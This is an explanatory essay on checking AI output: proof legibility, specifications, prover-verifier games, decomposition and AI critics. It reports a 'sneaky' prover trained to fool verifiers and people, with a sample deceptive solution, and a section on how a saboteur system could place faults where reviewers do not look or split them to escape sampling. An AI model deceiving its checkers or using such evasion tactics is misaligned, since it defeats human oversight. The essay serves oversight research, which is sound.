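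Better writing by AI may not be enough. Tao finds that current systems often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. People tend to leave traces in their writing of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI system could remove these traces, making the proof easy to read but hard to learn from.

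Yu and Jia call the opposing position accelerationist. On this view, people often use a method long before they understand it, as they used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous, and understanding may emerge once there are enough formal theorems. The example of calculus doesn't fit very well, because its early users had a strong intuitive grasp of the subject but lacked rigorous proofs, while a reader of a machine's proof may have the rigour without the intuition.

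How much of a proof people need to understand depends on how they will use the result. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always gives the right answer can use a verified theorem without following its proof, but a mathematician who wants to solve the next problem usually needs to understand the ideas in the proof.

Understanding also helps protect against false acceptance. Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so is likely to notice if the statement is silly. When a program checks the lines instead, nobody checks whether the statement makes sense unless they do so deliberately.

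AI systems may also construct proofs differently from the way people do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. One of the models did so three times. For each proposition, a model could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Li and colleagues compared these citations with those in a standard English translation. They measured the overlap between two proofs as the number of citations the proofs shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.37 between AI and human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of the human ones. Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems tend to argue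 from basic principles where a person would cite an established result.

Part of this difference probably arises because the models were told to list everything they used, whereas Euclid's text often leaves basic assumptions unstated. About 68% of the AI proofs followed the same argument as the human one at a different level of detail. The study also compares the AI proofs with only one human text, so it can't separate AI style from the ways any modern author might differ from Euclid. And citing every assumption may make a proof easier to check, even if the main idea becomes harder to see.

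### Programs and their specifications

A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. A proof can show that the program meets it for every possible input, which testing cannot do. But the proof is only as useful as the specification. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

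People can leave much less obvious requirements out of a specification. For the 10,000-line change whose reviewer had an hour, part of the specification could be that the new version must give the same output as the old one for every input that doesn't involve the new feature. A proof would confirm this, which the reviewer could not otherwise do in an hour. The reviewer would still have to read the definition of "doesn't involve the new feature" and the specification of the feature itself. The new version could also give the same output while running ten times more slowly or writing customers' passwords to a log file, if nobody had thought to rule that out.

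A specification also describes an idealised computer. Kallel and El Louadi cite the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that no proof about a program can establish how a physical machine will behave. Yu and Jia give two modern examples, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel. Both have formal proofs of correctness but depend on hardware and other software that nobody has fully verified.

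Kallel and El Louadi recommend that organisations assign a named person to review each specification and set aside time for it. Otherwise, they expect the review to be skipped without anyone noticing, because the program's proof will pass whether or not it happens. For cryptography, they advise against accepting a claim that a code is hard to break just because it has a Lean proof, since the definition of "hard" may be new.

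### Output with no formal statement

Much of what people ask AI systems for has no formal statement. No proof can show whether a forecast is right before the events happen. A medical diagnosis depends on facts about the patient, and strategic advice depends on what the client values, which the client may not have worked out. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a clear explanation.

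The same is true of much of science. Sienicki and Sienicki are extending their audits to physics, chemistry and biology, where a derivation can be valid even though the model behind it is wrong. In physics, a reviewer has to check whether the approximations hold in the case at hand. In biology, it matters more whether the mechanism matches what experiments show.

Some of this output has parts that a program can check. A program can confirm that the probabilities in a forecast add up to 100%. It can also confirm that a tax return applies the right rates to the figures in it, but it can't determine whether a dinner was a business expense.

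## Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A proof checker such as Lean needs a formal statement, but a language model can judge an argument in ordinary English. Developers can therefore use a small language model as a checker and train a larger one to write solutions that the small one judges accurately. They hope solutions written for a weak model will also be easy for a person in a hurry to check. Researchers call this training a prover-verifier game, and they have tested it mostly on school arithmetic.

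### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover and the verifier are both neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore gains by sending good evidence when the true answer is yes and misleading evidence when it is no, so the verifier has to learn to reject the misleading evidence.

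Let x be the question, y the true answer and z the prover's message, and let p(a | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives answer a. Training adjusts each network to reduce its own loss:

- verifier's loss = −log p(y | x, z)
- prover's loss = −log p(yes | x, z)

The outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, most of which fail. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to decode any pattern in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier chooses its strategy after receiving the question, it can choose to give that question's answer without checking anything.

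The game works if the verifier commits to a rule first, before it knows the question. The rule must then work against any message on any question, just as a marking scheme published before an exam must be one that no wrong answer can satisfy. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version, the outcomes in which neither side gains by changing, are exactly the ones that meet completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the verifier can follow at least one such rule.

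In one test, the networks received images made of a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares. Each image contained one plus sign, and the question was whether the plus had a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of an image, so it relied on the prover to show it where to look. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, which serve as a certificate. When the true answer was no, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject these.

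A verifier can also do well in training without checking the evidence, by learning to spot some irrelevant difference between the prover's honest and dishonest messages. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it. They also used an optimisation program to search directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier still made almost no mistakes. Another verifier, whose prover had always cooperated during training, accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

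### From yes or no to worked solutions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics, where the prover has to find an answer as well as justify it. A single language model plays the prover in two roles, and the prompt sets which one. In the helpful role, it has to convince the verifier with a correct solution, and in the sneaky role with an incorrect one. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and from 100,000 similar examples that ChatGPT generated. The prover and the verifier trained on separate halves of the data.

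Training goes in rounds:

1. Collect solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and train a small model, the verifier, to give each one a score V. In the first round, the solutions come from the prover as it was before the game.
2. Train the prover. Give it a role at random, let it write a batch of solutions, and reward it according to the verifier's scores and the known answers.
3. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
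4. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting state, and begin again.

In step 1, the verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Its loss is −log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%, so the loss falls as the right solution's score rises relative to the wrong one's. Only the verifier's training data carries over between rounds. Each new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that earlier provers found, so the next prover has to find tricks that still work.

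For the prover's reward, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. Let a be +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it does not. Then:

- reward = a × V′, if V′ is above zero
- reward = −1, otherwise

Suppose a batch of four solutions has scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the average is 2:

| Solution | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
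|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C, right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A solution has to convince the verifier more than the average one does before its correctness makes any difference to the reward.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A solution earned the verifier's score if its correctness fitted the role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked less well, probably because the two roles soon settled into different styles. A very small model could tell the styles apart, so a verifier could separate right solutions from wrong ones by style without checking the mathematics. With the main reward, the roles were easy to tell apart in early rounds but hard to tell apart by the last round.

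### What the equilibrium theorem assumes and proves

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem similar to the one by Anil and colleagues. It covers any reward r(v, q), where v is the verifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The theorem assumes that:

- any solution that fits the role earns more than any that does not: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂
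- among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more: if v₁ > v₂, then r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1)
- the prover can write any solution to any problem, and every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution
- the verifier commits first, and the prover then responds in the best possible way.

Under these assumptions, a verifier and a helpful prover are part of an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness. An equilibrium must be sound because the sneaky prover can write anything. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, so this would not be an equilibrium. Similarly, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong would get a higher reward by switching to a right solution.

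The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, so a flawless verifier has to be possible, which is a large assumption for a small model or for a person with 45 seconds to check an answer. The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium either, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such guarantee for neural networks.

Their main reward also breaks the theorem's first condition. The theorem requires every right solution to get a higher reward than any wrong one, but in the table the helpful prover gets −1 for both the wrong solution B and the right solution C. They accepted this because it helped training converge. The theorem gives a reason for designing the game this way, but only experiments can show whether the training works.

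### Which sizes of verifier worked

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. Kirchner and colleagues compared their sizes by the computing used in the first stage of training. The game worked with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, but failed with one verifier far below that range and one far above it.

When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One solution to a problem about people's ages began with many sentences about introducing "useful concepts" and ended with a sum of money. A verifier this small may be unable to check the work. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were also hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect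 that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also acknowledge that better training settings might have prevented the problems in both cases.

If the verifier has to stay within a certain fraction of the prover's size, that requirement could limit the method. Developers would need larger verifiers as provers grew, and a verifier that understands text better than people do would no longer force the prover to write for people.

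After the first round, provers trained only to fool verifiers a hundredth of their size did not succeed within 8,000 training steps. Some provers kept fooling verifiers a thousandth of their size until round 4.

### People with 45 seconds

The main human test used 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues left out four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

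Training the model for correctness alone made people less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems it could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. Over the rounds of the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model.

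None of the wrong solutions in this test came from the sneaky prover, so the test shows only that people got better at noticing a helpful prover's errors. Soundness also covers wrong solutions written to deceive.

The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute to judge each solution. They spotted the sneaky prover's errors fairly often, but less often in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline in accuracy, or practice could have made a real decline look smaller. The decline appears in the paper's abstract without this warning.

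If the fall was real, it supports the idea that similar errors fool small models and people. It also means training made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, since the verifier learned from new examples in every round and the contractors did not. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of walls. A gallon covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons, which rounds up to three. In a sneaky solution from late in training, the figure is given as 3.25 gallons and rounded up to four, so each flatmate's share comes to $100 instead of $75. The rest of the arithmetic is correct.

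Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the deceptive solutions could help train AI systems to criticise other systems' work. But the same model writes both the helpful and the deceptive solutions, so a company that released it as a helpful prover would also be releasing a model trained to deceive.

The choice of problems also limits the result. Most adults could check these sums in a few minutes, so the contractors lacked time more than knowledge. The experiment cannot show whether writing for a weak model would help a reader who could not judge the work even with unlimited time.

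### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, a term they take from Leike.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how much better people judge the legible solutions. Suppose, with invented rates, that a reader accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones when they are legible, but 80% of right ones and 50% of wrong ones when they are not. For 100 problems, this gives:

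| Prover | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, 60% accurate | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Hard to read, 80% accurate | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| Legible, 80% accurate | 72 | 4 | 95% |

With these rates, the reader is much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions are legible. But the legible prover makes so many more mistakes that the solutions the reader accepts are hardly more reliable, and the reader ends up with ten fewer correct ones. A legible prover that kept its accuracy would be far more useful than either.

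Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated the legibility tax. In their experiment, the same text was both the model's working and its explanation to the verifier, and a model may solve more problems if its working can be untidy. They suggest using one model to solve the problem and training another to turn the working into a legible solution. They could also have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to read, although they know of no principled way to decide when to stop.

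### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this separation. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for a verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, which is all "faithful" means here. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

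A frozen solver will sometimes be wrong, so Kim and Lee took the requirement that the prover always be right out of the definition of completeness. Their condition applies only to right answers. For a prover π and a verifier v:

- Completeness: for every x, if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.

A system can now be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong. Kim and Lee's version of soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, whatever kind of system wrote it. They prove that in their game, too, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and both conditions hold. Their proof also relies on a perfect verifier.

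They used Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, as solver and translator. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model with about a fifth as many parameters. On 1,024 test problems similar to those in GSM8K, they found:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. This was nearly guaranteed, because the prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer. The important question is whether the translations are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

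The 22.3% figure is also weak evidence against the older game. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and a different verifier loss, and they stopped the game in its fourth round. Their prover also could not work through the problem before writing its proof, which they say may have been another main cause of the lost accuracy.

One published example casts doubt on whether the translations are legible. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation calculated 126 and gave the answer 168 without including the addition. The sneaky translation also calculated 126 but gave that as its answer.

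Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting straight to the point, but it omits the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The sneaky version is arguably more convincing, because its answer at least matches its last calculation. The solver's own working was easier to check than either version. A single example can't show how common this is, but people in the experiment by Park and colleagues also found missing steps the hardest errors to notice.

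When the solver is wrong, as it is on 43% of the test problems, training still favours making its answer fairly convincing. This is because a faithful translation that convinces the verifier loses at most about 1.7 points, while one with a below-average score loses 2.

A translation can also justify the solver's answer with reasoning the solver never used. The prompt asks for the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score. This does no harm in arithmetic, but the reader of a forecast could end up judging an argument that was not used to make it.

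### Rewarding reasoning that another model can use

Other researchers have tried simpler rewards, based on whether a second model can use the first one's reasoning. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which two models write each solution together. A coin toss decides whether each word comes from the stronger model, which is being trained, or from a weaker model that stays fixed. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right, so the stronger model does best by writing text that the weaker one can continue.

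In West and colleagues' main example, the stronger model was a version of Llama-2 that repeated its calculations inside double angle brackets, a notation the weaker model did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of the stronger model's solutions containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the weaker model's 24%. When the stronger model was trained alone by the same method, the notation stayed at 99% and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The weaker model therefore seems to have caused the change in notation but not the loss of accuracy. In other runs, the weaker model wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the stronger one switched from English to that language.

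These results show that a model can adapt to a weaker partner without anyone defining clear writing. They are poor evidence that the text became clearer to people, because a person can easily read a sum in angle brackets and may find it helpful. West and colleagues did not test the text on human readers.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) proposes a related reward, based on whether another model can reach the right answer by continuing the first model's reasoning from a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to code as well as mathematics. A planner writes the reasoning, and a fixed second model, the executor, turns it into the finished program or answer. The planner's reward is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the executor's results. The pair performed better with this reward than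 with one based only on the finished result.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied 40 kinds of task, many outside mathematics, such as logic puzzles. They removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and asked a verifier model to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers matched. After training for correctness alone, the reasoning was sufficient less often on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task about rearranging tables of numbers, the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan even when accuracy improved.

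Yu and colleagues then added sufficiency to the reward. The reasoning became more self-contained, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers removed any restatement of the question.

This is some evidence that improving legibility need not reduce accuracy, but Yu and colleagues used a verifier stronger than the model being trained. A strong verifier can fill in gaps that a weaker one could not, and they acknowledge that reasoning can pass their test with necessary steps missing. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently and often relying on strong AI judges.

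*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also finds that training for correctness alone makes reasoning less legible, though only by 2.1 points on its scale. Training with several different listener models kept the average score high, at 94.1.

Rewarding a model for leading another model to the right answer encourages completeness, but it doesn't teach a verifier to reject wrong answers, which soundness requires. *Correct Is Not Enough* partly addresses this by using examples that pair good reasoning with plausible versions containing planted flaws, though these are easier to catch than flaws a prover has learned to hide.

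### A weak model in place of a person

Training takes far more judgements than people could supply, which is the main reason to use a model as the reader. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well the results carried over from small models to people.

But small models and people don't always make the same mistakes. An early sneaky solution to a problem about selling lemonade got a high score from the verifier even though it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the seller's relatives. Few people would accept it. Later verifiers learned to reject such nonsense, but their remaining weaknesses may differ from people's. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the game without roles, in which the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. The verifiers generally became more robust, but people's accuracy did not clearly improve. This last result also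 comes from the flawed pilot.

A small model processes every word of a long solution, while a person with 45 seconds may have to skim, so training against the model does not directly reward the prover for being brief.

The game also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the prover's solution fitted its role. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly about subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

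In code review, developers could train on old changes whose bugs have since been found. But a change with no known bug may still contain one, and training would then reward the helpful prover for defending the faulty change.

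## Splitting a large judgement into small ones

A model trained to write for a weaker checker may produce clearer work, but 10,000 clear lines still take far more than an hour to check. Decomposition deals with the length by dividing a question that is too large for one reader into smaller and smaller questions, until each fits the time available, and then combining the answers. A publisher does this when one person checks a book's dates, another checks its quotations, and an editor uses both reports to decide whether the book is ready.

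### Two proposals from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification, which repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
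4. Developers train the model to give that answer by itself.

The model starts by answering at random, so at first it can learn only what the person could answer without help. Once it answers simple questions well, the person can use those answers to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns these too. If the question is which of two public transport designs is better, the person might ask the model about the cost, likely use and risks of each, then decide how much each factor matters, which is how the person's values enter the training.

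Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after, say, 40 shuffles. The first subquestion was where the item would be after 20 shuffles, and the second was where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more. The model learned these problems almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a short program, rather than a person, divided the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can divide real problems.

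The subquestions also exist only during training. The finished model answers in one go, so a reader has no smaller pieces to check unless the developers make the model supply them.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, divides the work of judging an answer instead of the work of producing it. Developers first train assistants on tasks that people can judge unaided. Those assistants then help people judge a more capable system, which can help them judge the next. A person training a system to write fantasy novels, for example, would otherwise have to read and assess entire novels. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops, and the person would base a score on their reports.

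The list of things to assess has to be complete, because training can make anything left off it worse. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose the list and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants would grow into larger ones later.

### Summarising a book piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained.

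People trained the model by writing their own summaries and by choosing the better of two the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a person could approve a summary that accurately repeated a mistake in one of them.

People took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long in total as one of the small tasks. But checking every piece would have saved no time. Wu and colleagues estimate that a person needed two and a half minutes to read a passage and another minute and a half to compare two summaries of it, or more than 13 hours for 200 passages. The method saved time because people checked a small share of the pieces and the model did similar work on the rest. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each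 book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored five. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than summaries by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks, because the final summary contained the errors from every level below.

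Some errors came from splitting books into pieces. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that better summaries of each piece would not prevent. If a novel builds up resentment between two people through dozens of tiny details, each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, and the summary of the whole book then omits its main theme.

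The tree of summaries lets a reader trace many claims back to their source. Someone who doubts a sentence in the final summary can find the lower-level summary it came from, then the one below that, and finally the passage in the book.

### AI critics

A reader can ask an AI critic, a model that looks for faults, which parts deserve attention, rather than dividing the work evenly. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to list everything wrong with a summary. Those who also saw eight criticisms from a model, and could adopt any they agreed with, found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

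To check that the extra faults were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% with the critic. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of unaided readers' criticisms. Assisted readers were therefore barely less accurate, but they made more invalid criticisms in total because they made more criticisms.

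Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could often detect that an answer was poor without being able to point out what was wrong with it. They found no clear evidence that this gap was smaller in larger models. A critic model that reports no fault may therefore still have detected that the answer is poor.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find such bugs. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the same code and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT found substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did.

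The critic also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. The researchers could make it produce longer lists, which contained more real faults but also more false ones. When contractors edited the critic's list, the resulting reviews contained about as many real bugs as the critic's own and fewer invented ones.

The same critic then reviewed answers that a person had rated flawless during ChatGPT's training. Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critic, second raters lowered the rating of answers rated flawless that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% excludes answers in which the critic found no problem.

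All this code was short. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that depend on many separate lines, which are among the hardest to find when reviewing 10,000 lines.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss now

Models have improved greatly since then, but their error rates still depend heavily on the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which the AI model Claude reviewed five short functions, each with one textbook bug, such as counting one item too many. It found all five every time. Recognising the next bugs required knowledge of how the particular business worked, which the reviewers did not have. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five reviews of that function, the AI system reported a different problem and declared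 the function correct.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives AI the easier job of checking warnings from conventional programs that scan code for possible bugs. Companies already use these programs, and many of the warnings are false. The best AI method sorted real warnings from false ones with 93–94% accuracy, and its explanations cut the time people needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. But the AI could judge only the faults that the scanner had reported, and these were mainly errors in how programs use memory, which follow fairly clear patterns.

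An AI review may not help people find more of the faults that matter. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more of the minor issues but not more of the serious ones, and saved no time. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a debugging experiment in which programmers working without AI solved more tasks correctly than those who had it.

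Some projects now spend a lot of time dismissing reports of faults that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security holes. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), they ended the scheme after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. At that rate, a maintainer who needed ten minutes to dismiss each false report would spend over three hours on them for every real one.

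Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a common encryption library, had a security hole, even though some of them were told to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

### A thousand steps

Suppose a piece of work has 1,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole to be right 95% of the time, the error rate would have to fall from one step in 1,000 to about one in 19,500.

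Checking the steps again can achieve much of this. If a checker catches 90% of the wrong steps and somebody corrects them, the error rate per step falls to one in 10,000, and the whole is right 90% of the time. Another checker that also catches 90% of the remaining errors raises this to 99%. But if the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, it catches nothing new and the figure stays at 90%. Because of shared blind spots, the 80 agents that endorsed the OpenSSL hole provided far less assurance than 80 independent checkers would have.

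A reader who can't check every step can check a random sample. The chance that a sample of n steps includes at least one faulty step is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of steps that are faulty and the work is much longer than the sample. If 1% of the steps are faulty, a sample of 300 gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A single fault among 1,000 steps is much harder to find, because the chance is simply the share of the work that the reader checks:

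| What is wrong | Chance with 50 steps checked | Chance with 300 steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the steps in a very long piece of work | 39% | 95% |
| One step in 1,000 | 5% | 30% |
| Two steps in 1,000 that do harm only in combination | 0.2% | 9% |

For the last row, the sample has to include both steps. All these figures are correct only if the reader recognises every fault they see. A reader who recognises only half would have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of finding a fault among the 300 steps in the first row.

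### Faults that somebody has placed

Accidental faults are often numerous, because a system that makes careless mistakes in one place tends to make them elsewhere. A saboteur may need only one fault, so the second and third rows of the table are a better guide to sabotage than the first.

Random sampling has one advantage against a deliberate fault. If nobody can predict which 50 steps the reader will choose, the fault has a 5% chance of being among them wherever it is. Reviewers who always read the main functions and skip the configuration files lose this advantage, because a system trained on their verdicts can learn where they don't look. The system can also make the fault harder to recognise by making it resemble ordinary code or splitting it into two harmless-looking pieces.

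Sampling works better when the same system delivers work repeatedly. If the system plants one fault in each of 45 deliveries and a reader has a 5% chance of finding each fault, the reader has a 90% chance of finding at least one. The firm could then stop using the system. This helps if each fault does moderate damage, but not if the first one lets an attacker take over the firm's network.

### Judgements that depend on the whole

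Splitting up a piece of work assumes that people can judge its parts separately. They can check spelling this way, but not whether a novel's ending is satisfying or a company's strategy is coherent. In software, one part may send a distance in miles to another that reads it as kilometres, and a reviewer who sees only one of them will find nothing wrong. Checking every pair of parts soon becomes impractical, since the 200 passages of a book make 19,900 pairs and 10,000 lines of code make about 50 million. Even then, faults that involve three or more parts could be missed.

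Christiano and colleagues reply that the division doesn't have to be good. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from their answer, and the improvement can accumulate over many rounds. The trained model can also consider a problem as a whole, since it doesn't have to follow the steps that produced its training data. This is a reasonable defence of decomposition as a way to train a model. It is much less useful to a reviewer who has to accept or reject one piece of work today, because a verdict slightly better than a guess is not good enough.

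A better approach for the reviewer is to divide the question instead of the text. Chapter summaries lose the growing resentment between two characters, but a reviewer who asks of every chapter, "Is there any sign of resentment between these two?", can collect the tiny details and judge them together. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this by adding a specific question to every step of the summarising process. They judged that the final texts correctly answered 29 of 100 questions about books and films, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The numbers are rough, because they did the judging themselves and some of the questions seemed to belong to a different book, but the improvement is large.

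The method still fails if nobody thinks to ask the right question. A reviewer may ask whether any part confuses miles with kilometres, since that mistake is well known, but few would ask about a fault that nobody has met before. A second AI system can suggest questions that the first one left out, as Leike and colleagues propose, but neither the systems nor the reviewer can be sure that the list is complete.

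### Dividing the 10,000-line change

At 500 lines an hour, one reviewer can read a twentieth of the 10,000-line change in an hour. Twenty reviewers could each read a different twentieth, but that still takes 20 hours of work in total, and someone would also have to check whether the parts fit together.

Dividing the question can reduce the reviewer's work. Whether the change is safe to accept depends on whether the new feature does what the firm asked for, whether everything else still works and whether customers' data remains secure. To check security, the reviewer can start by finding where the program handles passwords. If a search finds 12 places, totalling 200 lines, the reviewer can read them in 24 minutes. This checks one important property of the change, provided the search missed nothing and passwords can't leak some other way.

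AI critics can examine the remaining code and report suspected faults. If the reviewer needs three minutes for each report, as people did for the memory warnings, they can check ten in half an hour.

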